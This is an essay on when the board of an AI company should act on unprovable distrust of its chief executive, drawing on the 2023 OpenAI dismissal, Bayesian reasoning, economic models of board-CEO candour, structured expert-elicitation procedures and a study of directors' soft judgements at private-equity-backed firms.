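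An engineer at an AI company who thinks a model's answers seem rehearsed may have to convince her manager, who has to convince the head of safety, who has to convince the chief executive before the board hears of it. At each step, someone weighs her unease against a table of test scores. If the board accepts only test scores as evidence, staff will learn to report those, and directors can end up with a long, accurate safety report that omits what worried the engineer most.

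Stein would let the person who has the knowledge make the decision, or at least have fewer layers of management. At an AI company that person is often an engineer or the head of safety. His argument therefore supports letting the head of safety delay a release, or letting engineers speak to directors privately, at least as well as it supports dismissing a chief executive. It supports dismissal best when the directors have first-hand knowledge, for example because the chief executive has repeatedly misled them in person.

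### How weak signs add up

Supporters of the view also need to show that many weak signs can amount to a strong case. Suppose a director initially thinks there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that the chief executive is misleading the board about safety. Over the next few years she sees ten small incidents, each 1.5 times as likely if her concern is sound as if it is unfounded. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, she should multiply the odds by 1.5 for each independent incident.

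One incident raises her estimate from 5% to about 7%, which would persuade nobody. But each incident multiplies the odds by 1.5, so ten multiply them by about 57.7. That takes the odds from 1 to 19 to roughly 3 to 1, a probability of about 75%. The thresholds in the earlier examples were 10% for delaying a release by a month and 50% for dismissal, so she would now have grounds for either step. A board that discards each incident because it proves nothing by itself would still put the probability at 5%.

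Multiplying the odds this way is valid only if the incidents are independent, meaning that nothing links them except the concern itself. Ten complaints from one colleague with a grudge are not independent, and neither are ten mishaps from one chaotic month. If the ten incidents share a source and count as only three, they multiply the odds by about 3.4, and the probability rises to only 15%. The director could still justify the delay but not the dismissal. Sutskever's memo should be discounted in this way because most of its screenshots came from Murati. The independent directors' own experiences count as separate evidence.

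People also easily forget the times when nothing happened. Suppose an incident occurs in 30% of months if the concern is sound and in 20% if it is unfounded. Each incident again multiplies the odds that the concern is sound by 1.5, and each month without an incident multiplies them by 0.7 / 0.8, or 0.875. If the ten incidents are spread over forty months, the thirty quiet months cancel almost all of their effect.

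| What the director counts | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the concern is sound |
|---|---|---|
| One incident | 1.5 | 7% |
| Ten independent incidents | 57.7 | 75% |
| Ten incidents with the weight of three | 3.4 | 15% |
| Ten independent incidents and thirty quiet months | 1.05 | 5% |

A pattern of incidents can therefore justify action when no single incident would, but the same ten incidents can also leave a careful director's view unchanged. The factor of 1.5 is also invented. Only the results of real dismissals, such as those researchers have studied at companies owned by private-equity firms, can show how much weight a director's impression deserves.

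### Problems that leaders cannot see

A related argument is about the dangers of a model more than a person's honesty. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it, and illegible if it is obscure or falls in a common blind spot. Legibility is a matter of degree, but he simplifies it into two classes. He argues that leaders are unlikely to release an AI while they can see an unsolved problem, but may well release one whose remaining problems are illegible to them. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release closer and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. He concludes that work on highly legible problems may do harm, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

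Dai was advising researchers on what to work on, but his reasoning also applies to a board that acts only on reasons it can state. Suppose such a board holds back a model because it fails a test for giving out dangerous chemistry advice. Management fixes the fault, the model passes the test and the board approves the release, although nobody has looked into the engineer's sense that the model's answers were rehearsed. One commenter on the essay drew nearly this conclusion, suggesting that the most important illegible problem may be that decision makers don't realise they should look beyond the problems legible to them.

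Several other commenters doubted that leaders hold back even when they can see a problem. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies into releasing a system with a demonstrated 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. If they are right, the main obstacle is leaders' tolerance for risk, and permission to act on judgement they cannot prove would not help a board that already ignores clear evidence. Dai's argument matters most for boards that take visible dangers seriously.

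A board could instead try to make its concern clear to others, for instance by paying for a new test. This is often better, but it will not always work. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai lists problems he has spent years explaining and expresses "some hopelessness" about ever making all of them clear to the people who matter. Many of these problems, such as the difficulty of winning an AI race while observing safety limits, are too large for any one board to settle.

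### Prejudice and faction

The main objection is that this view lets people present prejudice or self-interest as judgement. A director who dislikes a chief executive's manner can claim to see a pattern of worrying behaviour, and a group that wants control of the company can describe its takeover as oversight. Outsiders cannot check whether either is telling the truth.

One reader of Sabien's essay reported seeing this happen more than once. In the reader's illustration, Alice accidentally bumps into Bob, who dislikes her. Bob tells the organiser of their group that she also bumped into him two months ago and that this is exactly the behaviour the essay describes. The organiser, proud to apply a new idea, punishes Alice. A defender of the essay replied that people should write down each small incident and mention it lightly when it happens, then wait until the number is overwhelming.

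This is good advice for a board. The chief executive gets a chance to clear up a misunderstanding, and a note that a director wrote two years before a quarrel can't be a product of the quarrel. OpenAI's directors didn't give Altman that chance, because they kept their case from him until they had voted. But Bob could keep a list too. A list of only Alice's offences has the same fault as a count that leaves out the quiet months, so directors would also have to record times when the chief executive was candid even though candour was against his interest.

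Altman and Brockman reportedly alleged an "evil coup", which amounted to accusing their opponents of acting as a faction. Mowshowitz replies that the story of safety activists seizing the company was false and that Altman's allies spread it. He thinks the directors acted on ordinary misconduct by a chief executive, though he blames them for failing to explain it. He gives most weight to the allegation that Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. Mowshowitz thinks that lying to directors about one another to gain control of the board is enough by itself to justify dismissal. He concludes that the directors either had a duty to remove Altman or are lying about what happened.

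He leaves out the possibility that the directors sincerely believed things that were wrong or incomplete. His best example is also fairly easy to check, since McCauley could say whether she had wanted Toner to go. It helps to rebut the accusation of factionalism in Altman's case, but is little help to a board that has no such example. Sutskever's admission that he had waited for a board less friendly to Altman fits the accusation better, although someone with an honest concern would also have needed enough votes.

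Requiring a majority vote gives some protection, but much less if the other directors have adopted one director's opinion. Before a vote, each director could separately write down what he or she has seen first-hand, so that the board can tell whether the directors reached their judgements independently.

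## The view that boards should act only on reasons they can state

Some people who shared the aims of OpenAI's directors in 2023 criticised them for failing to explain Altman's dismissal. Writing ten days after it, Skeet (2023) supported the decision in *OpenAI’s board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice*, but noted that outsiders still did not know in what way Altman had not been straightforward. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* defends the idea of a nonprofit board controlling the company, but concludes that this one "botched its role badly". Zvi Mowshowitz defends the dismissal but not the directors' silence about their reasons.

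These writers wanted a better explanation, but they did not argue that the directors should have kept Altman if they could not give one. Others who worried about AI came closer to that position during the weekend of the dismissal. They thought a board must be able to defend such a decision to the company's employees and to partners like Microsoft, even if it tells the public nothing. Their view implies a general rule that directors should not take a drastic step, such as dismissing a chief executive, unless they can state their reasons.

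### What counts as stating a reason

People who demand reasons from a board may be applying any of three standards. The weakest is that a director knows what has made her worried. A stricter standard is that she can state her reason to her fellow directors clearly enough for them to question it. The strictest is that she can prove it in public with hard information.

A director might learn from outside testers that the chief executive misreported their views. She can tell her colleagues why she distrusts him by describing those conversations, but she cannot prove in public that he misreported the testers' views if they spoke in confidence and nobody took notes.

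Directors can state a reason for acting even on the engineer's unease about rehearsed answers if they know how often her past warnings were right. So requiring directors to state their reasons to one another rules out much less than requiring them to prove those reasons.

Requiring public proof would also rule out many ordinary dismissals. O'Reilly's *CEO Transitions*, a chapter on start-up boards, treats fraud and other illegal behaviour as clear-cut grounds for replacing a chief executive. But it describes most situations that lead to a change as subjective, and says they often involve long and difficult deliberation.

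### Four arguments for stating reasons

Putting a suspicion into words helps other people find mistakes in it. If a director says only that Altman "has a history of this", her colleagues have nothing to check. Sutskever's memo made a claim about Y Combinator that was at least specific enough to check.

Directors can also combine what they know. *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* models a board whose directors each have a private and unreliable impression of the chief executive's ability, and who discuss these impressions before voting. The chief executive may punish a director who votes for dismissal and loses, so a director with doubts about the executive has some reason to stay quiet. A rule that directors must explain themselves will not help if nobody dares to speak first. It can also lead a director to give the reason that sounds best instead of the one that moved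 her, and her colleagues will then check the wrong reason.

This argument supports stating reasons to fellow directors. Proving them in public would let more people look for errors, but a few well-informed colleagues could probably find many of the same errors.

A second argument is fairness to the accused. A chief executive can rebut a claim that he misreported a lawyer's opinion in a particular week, but not a statement that the board has lost confidence in him. In *Consulting Advice on Investigations into Possible CEO Misconduct*, Leblanc advises respecting the chief executive's procedural rights during an inquiry, and WilmerHale criticised OpenAI's directors for not letting Altman respond. Fairness requires directors to give their reasons to the chief executive, but not to the public.

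A chief executive's answer is less useful when the concern is about their honesty, because a skilled liar and an honest person whom the board has misunderstood will both have a good explanation. The answer helps the directors only if it contains something they can check, such as the name of someone who was in the room. Asking for an answer also warns the chief executive, which is why OpenAI's directors did not ask.

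Having to state reasons may also restrain factions and personal dislike. Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, points to New York Times reporting that OpenAI's directors had been fighting for more than a year, including over who should fill the empty board seats. According to the same reporting, a senior scientist and other researchers had earlier asked the board to remove Altman, failed, and left to form Anthropic. Given this history, outsiders could reasonably wonder whether the directors removed Altman to settle an old dispute.

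A director who suspects a faction will want to know whether colleagues have all heard the same case. *Going Public* (2026) gives some support for making the case to everyone together. In its model, a person privately learns a test result, proposes a project and tries to persuade a group whose members have different interests. She gains nothing by lobbying them one at a time, because any outcome she can achieve with separate messages she can also achieve by telling everyone the same thing. This result concerns persuasion, however, and a director may avoid an open meeting for another reason, such as the fear that someone will warn the chief executive.

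Courts do not treat such caution as proof of bad faith. In *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas*, the Market Basket case, three directors had heard rumours that the chief executive's lieutenants were preparing an employee walkout and a customer boycott. The three formed a committee to keep his one remaining ally on the board out of their deliberations, then suspended the chief executive while a law firm investigated. The court found that they had acted rationally and in good faith. They could tell one another their reason, although it still rested on rumour.

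Requiring directors to state their reasons only partly restrains a faction, because a determined group can usually find a respectable reason for what it already wants to do. Directors can make this harder by asking whether they would dismiss an executive they liked for the same conduct. To answer, they have to state the reason to their colleagues in general terms, but they don't have to prove it in public.

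The fourth argument is practical. The company needs staff to keep working for it and investors to keep funding it, and regulators may want to know whether its products are safe. If these people do not believe the board, they may be able to undo its decision. By this argument, the board needs more than a reason the directors can share among themselves, but how much more depends on the audience. A large investor may accept a confidential briefing, while seven hundred employees may want to see evidence.

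Skadden (2023), a law firm that advises boards on replacing chief executives, calls confidentiality critical but lists involving the relevant people too late as a common mistake. It recommends getting advice from internal and external experts well before any announcement. This preparation matters more when the announcement is harsh. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023) called the OpenAI board's statement "absolutely scathing" by the standards of corporate boards. Such a serious accusation makes people ask what Altman did, and the directors were not ready to answer.

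Investors do not seem to assume that directors who dismiss a chief executive have done their job well. *CEO Turnover and Director Reputation* (von Meyerinck, Romer and Schmid, 2021) studied outside directors who had forced out a chief executive at one company and were later up for re-election at another. Shareholders at the second company withheld 1.2 percentage points more of their votes from these directors than from comparable ones, an increase of about a fifth over the average. The effect appeared only in some kinds of dismissal, including those without a full succession in place, and no group of directors gained support. The penalty is small in absolute terms, and the study did not test whether a better explanation would have reduced it. The findings therefore support careful preparation more than they support giving reasons.

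Nor does a full explanation guarantee support, as Murati's signature on the staff letter showed.

### How the threat of dismissal affects what directors learn

Directors need good information to state good reasons, and much of it comes from the chief executive. A board that is quick to dismiss chief executives may receive less information from them.

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira set out this problem in a 2007 model of "friendly" boards. The board in their model advises the chief executive and monitors him. If he shares what he knows, he gets better advice but makes it easier for the directors to interfere with his plans. A more independent board interferes more, so he tells it less. Shareholders can therefore do better with a friendlier board that monitors him less closely.

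Ferreira and Li (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* that no one is dismissed in the 2007 model, and their own model adds dismissal. In it, a chief executive finds a possible deal and must assess it correctly for the company to profit. Without AI, she can do this alone half the time. When she can't, she can ask the board, which can assess any deal but may neglect other work while it helps. Asking also shows the board that she is probably less able than a new chief executive. Someone who couldn't assess one deal alone has on average only a one-in-three chance of assessing the next one alone, compared with one in two for someone new, so a board that cares only about profit will replace her.

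Let h be the probability that the board's help produces a profit, w the bonus she then receives, and V the value to her of keeping her job. Let a be the probability that the board dismisses her if she admits she needs help. If she says nothing, she loses the bonus but keeps the job. In a slightly simplified form of the model, she asks for help only if

h × w ≥ a × V

Suppose the bonus is $1 million, the board's help works 80% of the time and the job is worth $4 million to her. Asking for help gains her $0.8 million on average, so she will ask only if the chance of dismissal is 20% or less. If it is 50%, the risk of dismissal costs her $2 million on average, more than she gains by asking, so she keeps quiet about a deal the board could probably have rescued. Ferreira and Li conclude that shareholders should choose a board that sometimes keeps a chief executive it would do better to replace.

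They also find that a company could have a fully independent board if it could promise the chief executive enough severance pay, because she would then have little to fear from being candid with the board. They assume that companies cannot promise that much, since US tax rules and the firms that advise shareholders on voting discourage very large payments. Access to AI makes the problem worse, because a chief executive who can privately consult an AI system needs the board's advice less, so the board has to be even friendlier before she will ask for it. The heads of AI companies have access to some of the best of these systems.

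*Aggressive Boards and CEO Turnover* (Aghamolla and Hashimoto, 2021) also models a chief executive who may hide useful information to protect her career, but it reaches the opposite conclusion. It finds that shareholders can restore honest communication by choosing an aggressive board, one that replaces chief executives excessively. But such boards tend to dismiss talented managers, according to von Meyerinck and colleagues' summary of the paper.

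A small change to the inequality, which is not Aghamolla and Hashimoto's own, suggests how both conclusions can be right. Let s be the probability that the board dismisses her if she says nothing. She now asks for help if

h × w ≥ (a − s) × V

Her decision depends on how much more dangerous it is to speak than to stay silent. With the same figures, she will speak if the difference is no more than 20 percentage points. A board can narrow the difference by being gentler with people who admit problems or harsher with those who do not.

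| Type of board | Chance of dismissal if she admits a problem | If she hides it | If she has no problem | Does she admit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh only towards bad news | 50% | 0% | 0% | No |
| Friendly | 20% | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Aggressive towards everyone | 50% | 30% | 30% | Yes |
| Harsh towards concealment | 50% | 30% | 0% | Yes |

The aggressive board hears the truth, but it also dismisses 30% of the chief executives who had no problem to report. Ferreira and Li's board never does this, because in their model silence is a good sign and the directors dismiss only people who ask for help. Making their board tougher therefore raises the risk of speaking candidly but not the risk of staying silent. The disagreement probably comes mainly from this difference in whom a tough board dismisses.

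The result also depends on whether directors can commit themselves in advance. *Biased Boards* (Baldenius, Meng and Qiu, 2016) finds that a somewhat friendly board is best if it cannot make binding commitments and the chief executive starts with much better information. If the board can commit itself, or the chief executive knows little more than the directors do, a somewhat hostile board is best. AI companies often meet the conditions for a friendly board, since their directors depend heavily on management for technical information and can rarely bind themselves to a future vote. A summary of the same research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2024) adds that shareholders can also encourage candour by giving the chief executive more equity, though Altman held no direct stake in OpenAI.

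These models support protecting people who report bad news, but they give only indirect support to a rule about stating reasons. A board that dismisses a chief executive for admitting a failed safety test has a reason that anyone could state, yet it teaches the next one to hide failed tests. The last row of the table shows one way to protect people who report bad news without losing able leaders. In that row, the directors have a 30% chance of discovering a hidden problem, and they always dismiss the chief executive if they do. For this to work, they need sources of information other than the chief executive, and they have to be able to tell concealment from an honest misunderstanding, which will often take judgement that they cannot prove.

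### When directors cannot explain themselves publicly

A board may have a good reason that it cannot publish. The evidence may identify an employee who spoke in confidence, as Sutskever's memo would have identified Murati. A public accusation may lead to a lawsuit, or the details may reveal an exploitable weakness in a model. If boards had to prove their case in public, they could not act on the information that frightened employees are most likely to bring them.

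This objection is strong against requiring public proof but weak against requiring directors to state their reasons to one another, since they can discuss most confidential material in a closed meeting. If a source does not want the whole board to know her name, one director or an outside lawyer can speak to her and report what she said, how she knows it and whether anyone else has confirmed it. Her evidence then loses some weight because the other directors cannot question her, but they can still decide whether it is enough to act on.

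Directors who must protect a confidence can still explain part of their reasoning. They can privately brief a few senior executives and a major investor, or ask a source before the vote which parts of her account they may repeat. They can also describe the type of conduct and the number of people who reported it without naming anyone. Staff may not be satisfied, but they would know more than OpenAI's staff did in November 2023.

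If the directors cannot give a specific reason, they could announce a change of leadership without accusing anyone. This gives the chief executive less to dispute and lowers the risk of a lawsuit. It may also mislead his next employer, and a regulator may not learn that the directors had doubts about safety. They could tell the regulator privately, but they would have to decide whether a concern they cannot prove is strong enough to report.

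Directors who keep their reasoning secret can also hide a bad reason, or invent a better one later. They can guard against this by recording their reasons before they vote and giving the record to an outside lawyer. A court or a later board can then compare that record with what the directors said afterwards.

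## The view that boards should begin with small, reversible steps

The argument about proof and stated reasons has mostly been about dismissal, the most drastic thing a board can do to a chief executive. But worried directors can also ask a question, talk to staff or delay a release for a few weeks. These steps need much weaker grounds than dismissal, and the board can usually stop or reverse them if the worry proves unfounded. People who favour this approach think boards rarely have to choose between firing someone and doing nothing.

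OpenAI's directors may have missed some of these options, including some much smaller than the full inquiry that WilmerHale faulted them for skipping. Sutskever wrote in his memo that a colleague, Diane Yoon, had been present at meetings between Murati and Altman. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he never spoke to Yoon about those events and recalled no discussion with other directors about contacting her. An hour-long conversation with her might have given the board a second witness to some of what the memo described, though Altman might have heard about it.

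### Why directors seldom know when to use their power

In his 2022 essay *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, Holden Karnofsky traces the difficulty to the director's job. Directors have complete power over an organisation, but most of them give it only a few hours a year. It is often unclear which director is responsible for what, so each can assume that someone else will speak up. At a nonprofit, only the other directors can remove a director who does the job badly.

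Karnofsky also looked for guidance on when a board should seriously consider replacing a chief executive, and found very little he thought was good. When he asked prospective directors questions like this, they mostly said they didn't know and asked what he thought. Most boards he has seen either meddle in many decisions or approve whatever the chief executive proposes.

He draws on his own experience on and around many boards, and gives no real cases. He guesses that about half of what he says applies to for-profit companies. He is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, though he wrote the essay before the events at OpenAI and says it is not about any one organisation. Parts of his description fit OpenAI's board. Sutskever testified that he did not often interact with Toner or McCauley in 2023, and that he saw McCauley at the company's offices about as often as the board met.

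Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, gave the most coherent account of a director's job that Karnofsky found. He compares a board's attitude to a traffic light. On green, the chief executive decides and the board advises. On red, the directors know they need a new chief executive, even if the old one is still in place. On yellow, they have an unanswered question about the chief executive. Hoffman says that inexperienced directors leave a chief executive on yellow indefinitely, which hampers the whole company. He wants the board to agree that it is on yellow, how long that will last, and what would end it. Small steps give directors something useful to do while the board is on yellow.

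### A ladder of steps

| Step | Main cost | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Written question to the chief executive | A few hours; may put the chief executive on guard | A dated answer that directors can check later |
| Meeting without management | An hour or two | Whether other directors have noticed the same things |
| Direct access to staff | Directors' time; some loss of authority for managers | Doubts that never reach the board's reports |
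| Outside technical review | Weeks of work, fees, access to confidential systems | Whether an expert's unease survives a fresh look |
| Delayed release | Lost revenue; competitors may catch up | Results of tests that need more time |
| Limits on the chief executive's authority | Slower decisions; an open sign of distrust | Whether the chief executive accepts oversight |
| Leave during an inquiry | Weeks under a temporary leader; staff may revolt | What people will say when the chief executive is away |
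| Removal | Severance pay, disruption, possible reversal by staff and investors | Little that the board can still use |

A written question helps even if the chief executive answers it falsely, because the board then has a record of what the chief executive claimed and when. If the director in the earlier example had asked in writing whether the outside testers wanted more time, it would have been much harder for the chief executive to claim a misunderstanding.

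Karnofsky recommends closed sessions, in which directors talk without management, and advises boards to schedule them routinely. If the chair instead asks whether anyone wants one, anyone who says yes reveals that they have something negative to say. He also suggests making one director a staff liaison, who talks to employees often and offers them confidentiality. As part of a regular CEO review, one director can interview the CEO's direct reports. But Karnofsky warns that staff often hold back even when directors promise anonymity, so interviews that turn up no complaints are weak evidence that all is well.

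A board can limit a chief executive's authority in narrow ways that do little harm to an honest one. The board might require outside testers to report to it directly, or forbid the chief executive from dismissing the head of safety without its consent.

A board can reverse a decision to delay a release, but it may not be able to undo the release itself. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot recall the copies. The safety and security committee of OpenAI's board can now delay releases.

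Putting a chief executive on leave often can't be reversed, even though it looks like a reversible step. Market Basket's board put its chief executive on leave and later dismissed him. Staff at an AI company could threaten to resign over leave as readily as over a dismissal, so directors who are not ready to defend a dismissal are probably not ready to impose leave either.

Directors who trust the chief executive but worry about the model can go straight to a technical review or a delay, without taking each smaller step first.

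### How far apart the thresholds can be

Suppose a short delay does 1 unit of harm if the concern is unfounded (C) and 20 units of good if it is sound (B), in whatever units the directors choose. The action threshold is C / (B + C), so the delay is worth taking if the probability that the concern is sound is above 1/21, or about 5%. If removing the chief executive has a C of 50 and a B of 80, the threshold is 50/130, or about 38%.

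Directors who put the probability at 15% should therefore delay the release and keep the chief executive. The delay gains them 0.15 × 20 − 0.85 × 1, or 2.15 units on average, while removal would lose them 30.5. If they considered only removal, they would do nothing, perhaps thinking this was careful, and miss the gain from a delay.

The figures are invented, but the gap does not depend on their exact values. Even if the delay cost five times as much, its threshold would rise only to 5/25, or 20%.

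### When information is worth its price

A step can also be worth taking for what directors learn from it. The value of information is how much better they can expect to do by learning something before they decide. It is zero if no possible result would change what they do.

Suppose that the directors can commission an inquiry into the chief executive. Let s be the probability that it reports a problem if the concern is sound, and f the probability that it reports one if the concern is unfounded. If the directors would otherwise keep the chief executive, and would remove him or her only after an adverse report, the inquiry is worth

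p × s × B − (1 − p) × f × C

where B and C are the benefit and cost of removal. With p at 25%, s at 80% and f at 10%, this comes to 0.25 × 0.8 × 80 − 0.75 × 0.1 × 50, or 12.25 units. The directors should commission the inquiry if it costs less than that. The same inquiry would be useless for this decision if they were already nearly sure either way.

| Estimate before the inquiry | After an adverse report | After a clean report | What the directors do |
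|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 1% | Keep the chief executive in both cases |
| 25% | 73% | 7% | Remove only after an adverse report |
| 90% | 99% | 67% | Remove in both cases |

A free inquiry could change the decision on removal when the directors' estimate was between about 7% and 74%. An inquiry that cost 4 units would be worth commissioning between about 13% and 67%. These limits correspond to Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds, between which a doctor should test before treating. Outside these limits, an inquiry can still affect other steps. At 5%, for example, a clean report would take the probability well below the threshold for a delay, so the release could go ahead.

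A small step, such as asking the chief executive about a concern, can still be useless. If the chief executive would send the same reassuring reply whether or not the concern was sound, the reply should not make the directors any more or less worried. Asking then helps only if they can check the answer against something else, such as the testers' own notes.

### How directors can sharpen a vague worry

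A director can start with a dated log of incidents that also covers the months when nothing happened. Each entry should record who saw the incident, how management explained it, and who else could confirm it, so the board knows who to talk to.

The directors can then write down, separately and before any discussion, how likely they think it is that the concern is sound. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a tested procedure for this. Each person studies the question and privately gives a best estimate with a lower and an upper bound. The group then sees all the estimates and discusses the reasons for them, and everyone privately estimates again. Nobody has to agree, because an organiser combines the second estimates, for example by averaging them. Specialists already use the protocol for AI risk. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts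 write out a rationale for each estimate before they hear one another's.

Suppose four directors write 10%, 10%, 15% and 60%. The others should first ask the director who wrote 60% what she knows. She may have seen something they haven't, or understood the question differently. "Cannot be trusted on safety" could mean that the chief executive lies about safety or merely that he is careless about it, and these call for different steps.

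It helps to split the question into parts. A director might think it 80% likely that a statement to the board was false. If it was false, she thinks it 50% likely that the chief executive knew, and if he knew, 50% likely that he would also mislead the board about a dangerous model. Multiplying these gives a 20% chance that all three are true, which may be lower than her first impression. Her colleagues can then dispute each estimate separately.

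Each director should also write down what would change their mind. One might write, "If the testers agreed to the schedule, I would lower my estimate to 10%." The board can then see which fact is most worth checking. If a director cannot think of anything that would lower their estimate, no inquiry will settle the matter for them, and the other directors should know that before paying for one.

Boards can assign someone to argue the other side, but the evidence that this helps is modest. *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* reports that real dissent has improved decisions more than dissent from a devil's advocate. A director who sincerely doubts the concern is therefore probably a better critic than one assigned to argue against it. *Conflict in intensive care units*, a 2026 paper on medical teams, cites meta-analyses in which disagreement about the task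 was only weakly linked to team performance overall. The link was stronger for senior teams and for the quality of particular decisions, which is somewhat encouraging for boards.

Finally, directors can agree on triggers and deadlines in advance. For example, they might resolve to vote on limiting the chief executive's authority if two testers confirm by 1 March that they asked for more time and that he knew, and to close the matter otherwise. A trigger has to be something directors can observe, so "if trust gets worse" won't do. Without a trigger, directors can keep accepting innocent explanations indefinitely. Karnofsky's trigger for attention is that the full board should spend more time on a possible irreversible risk if about a third of its members think it is a big deal.

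### Whether structure improves group judgement

In the best direct test of the IDEA protocol, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming, Walshe and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups. The participants predicted 14 quantities related to the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a destructive starfish on one reef, and the researchers later compared the answers with measurements. In the first round, the typical group's average had an error score of 0.032, compared with 0.042 for the typical individual.

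Discussion then improved accuracy a little more. Of the 58 people who completed the second round, 44 changed at least one best estimate, and 36 of those became more accurate overall. Six of the eight groups improved slightly. Some of the largest individual gains came from clearing up ambiguous wording. Hemming and colleagues also found that neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy on the topic. If the same is true of boards, directors should be slow to defer to the most senior person.

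A larger body of evidence comes from attempts to predict whether published social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. In *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023), five groups used the IDEA protocol to assess 25 such findings. Their combined judgements were right 84% of the time, but some participants may already have known the results. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that in the much bigger programme that followed, structured groups were right 76% of the time and prediction markets 78%. Each figure uses the measure most favourable to that method. About half of the findings tested in the programme held up, so both methods did far better than guessing. But the markets did as well without structured discussion,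 which suggests that much of the gain comes from combining many people's judgements.

Older research points the same way. In a 1999 review that *BARD* (2020) summarises, Rowe and Wright found that anonymous rounds of estimates and feedback generally beat free discussion, at least for short-term forecasts and judgements of quantities.

It is less clear whether a group should average its members' estimates or talk until it agrees. Fraser and colleagues avoid consensus because it can reward conformity. But in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (2026), Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues found that groups of four who agreed on an answer in a chatroom had an error of 0.72, against 1.18 for the average of their first guesses. In a second experiment, groups told to break the question into parts did better than groups told to combine their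 guesses, though the effect was small and uncertain. *Deliberation in Guesstimation* reports from earlier studies that discussion improves answers if the members who know more are also more confident. On a board, the most confident director may be an old friend of the chief executive rather than the person who knows most. Directors can use both methods by writing private estimates, discussing the parts of the question and estimating privately again before they vote.

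Participants in all these studies answered questions with checkable answers and were not judging a colleague who could affect their careers. The studies support using the procedure for questions such as whether a model will fail a new test, but give only indirect support for using it to judge whether a chief executive is honest.

### Warnings, lost evidence and endless inquiry

OpenAI's directors thought any visible step would alert Altman, and his attempt to have Toner removed from the board gives that fear some support.

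Suppose, using the earlier figures, that an inquiry gives the chief executive time to organise, so that half of the later attempts at removal fail. The inquiry is then worth half as much. Directors who put the probability above about 50% would do better to remove the chief executive at once, whereas without this risk they should inquire first up to about 74%. The objection is therefore much stronger for directors who are already fairly sure than for those at 25%, who don't yet have grounds for removal. The calculation also assumes that an immediate removal would last, but when OpenAI's directors removed their chief executive without warning, the removal lasted five days.

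A board can reduce the risk of revealing a suspicion by making the quieter steps routine before it has one. If every board meeting includes a session without management and a staff liaison talks to engineers every month, nobody can infer a suspicion from one more conversation. If the worry concerns a model and the directors still trust the chief executive, secrecy matters little and management will probably help with the review.

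Evidence can also disappear once people know that the board is looking. The usual remedy is to have a lawyer copy the relevant messages before anyone asks a pointed question, although staff who handle the request may tell others about it. Directors should keep their own records too. Lawyers now hold copies of the memos that Sutskever sent by self-deleting email, but a board that relied on such a message could lose the evidence for its own case.

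Small steps can also do harm when there are many of them. With the figures above, twenty needless delays do as much harm as one justified delay prevents, and each will do more if customers start to leave. When directors consider a fifth delay, they should therefore judge its effects on top of those of the first four.

The most serious danger is that boards will take small steps instead of deciding. Each step feels responsible, and each report gives directors a reason to wait for the next. Hemming and colleagues note that collecting more data can be slow and costly, does not guarantee a better decision and can allow harm. Hoffman's time limit only partly solves this, because the majority that sets a deadline can also extend it. A director who proposes another inquiry should have to name a result that would change her vote, and the board should vote now if nobody can name one.

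Setting a safe default works better than setting a deadline. The board can rule that a model stays unreleased until a majority approves it, so the safer option stays in place if the directors can't decide. This is harder to do with a chief executive, because few boards would agree to a rule that removes the chief executive unless the directors vote to keep them.

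## How accurate are directors' unprovable judgements of a CEO?

Whether a board should act on distrust it cannot prove depends partly on how often such distrust is right. Researchers usually can't check this, because boards rarely reveal what they think of a chief executive and companies rarely give the real reason one left.

The best evidence comes from Central and Eastern Europe and Central Asia after the collapse of the Soviet Union. *Monitoring Managers* (Cornelli, Kominek and Ljungqvist, 2012) followed 473 firms in 19 countries between 1993 and 2010. Private-equity funds, which pool investors' money to buy stakes in companies, had invested in all of the firms and had seats on their boards. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development had put money into the funds.

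The bank's staff wrote a confidential report on each firm twice a year. They interviewed fund managers and chief executives, read the funds' notes of board meetings, checked the accounts and visited the sites. Only the bank would read the reports, so nobody had much reason to be tactful, and a fund manager who misled the bank risked losing future investment from it. The researchers therefore knew roughly what each board knew. They also knew who had been fired. The firms employed 665 chief executives over the period and fired 181 of them, while only 11 left by choice.

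### How the researchers coded soft information

The hard information was each firm's performance against its budget. Every year the board and the chief executive agreed on targets for sales and profit, and the researchers scored the results from 1 (far below budget) to 5 (far above).

For the soft information, the researchers read the directors' comments and recorded three yes-or-no judgements for each firm and year. The first was whether directors thought the chief executive incompetent or wrong for the firm. In one report, directors complained of a "lack of leadership … and overall lack of discipline and political skill", which no shareholder or court could have verified. The other two were whether directors blamed poor results on a particular decision, such as a badly timed bet on the Polish currency, and whether they blamed bad luck, such as a fire that destroyed a firm's warehouses.

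Directors' judgements that a chief executive was incompetent often did not match the firm's figures. In 46.4% of the cases in which directors first made this judgement, the firm had met or beaten its targets the year before. In 89% of the cases in which a firm missed its targets, directors did not go on to judge the chief executive incompetent. Either the directors saw something that the figures did not show, or they were expressing dislike. Only the firms' later results could help to distinguish these explanations.

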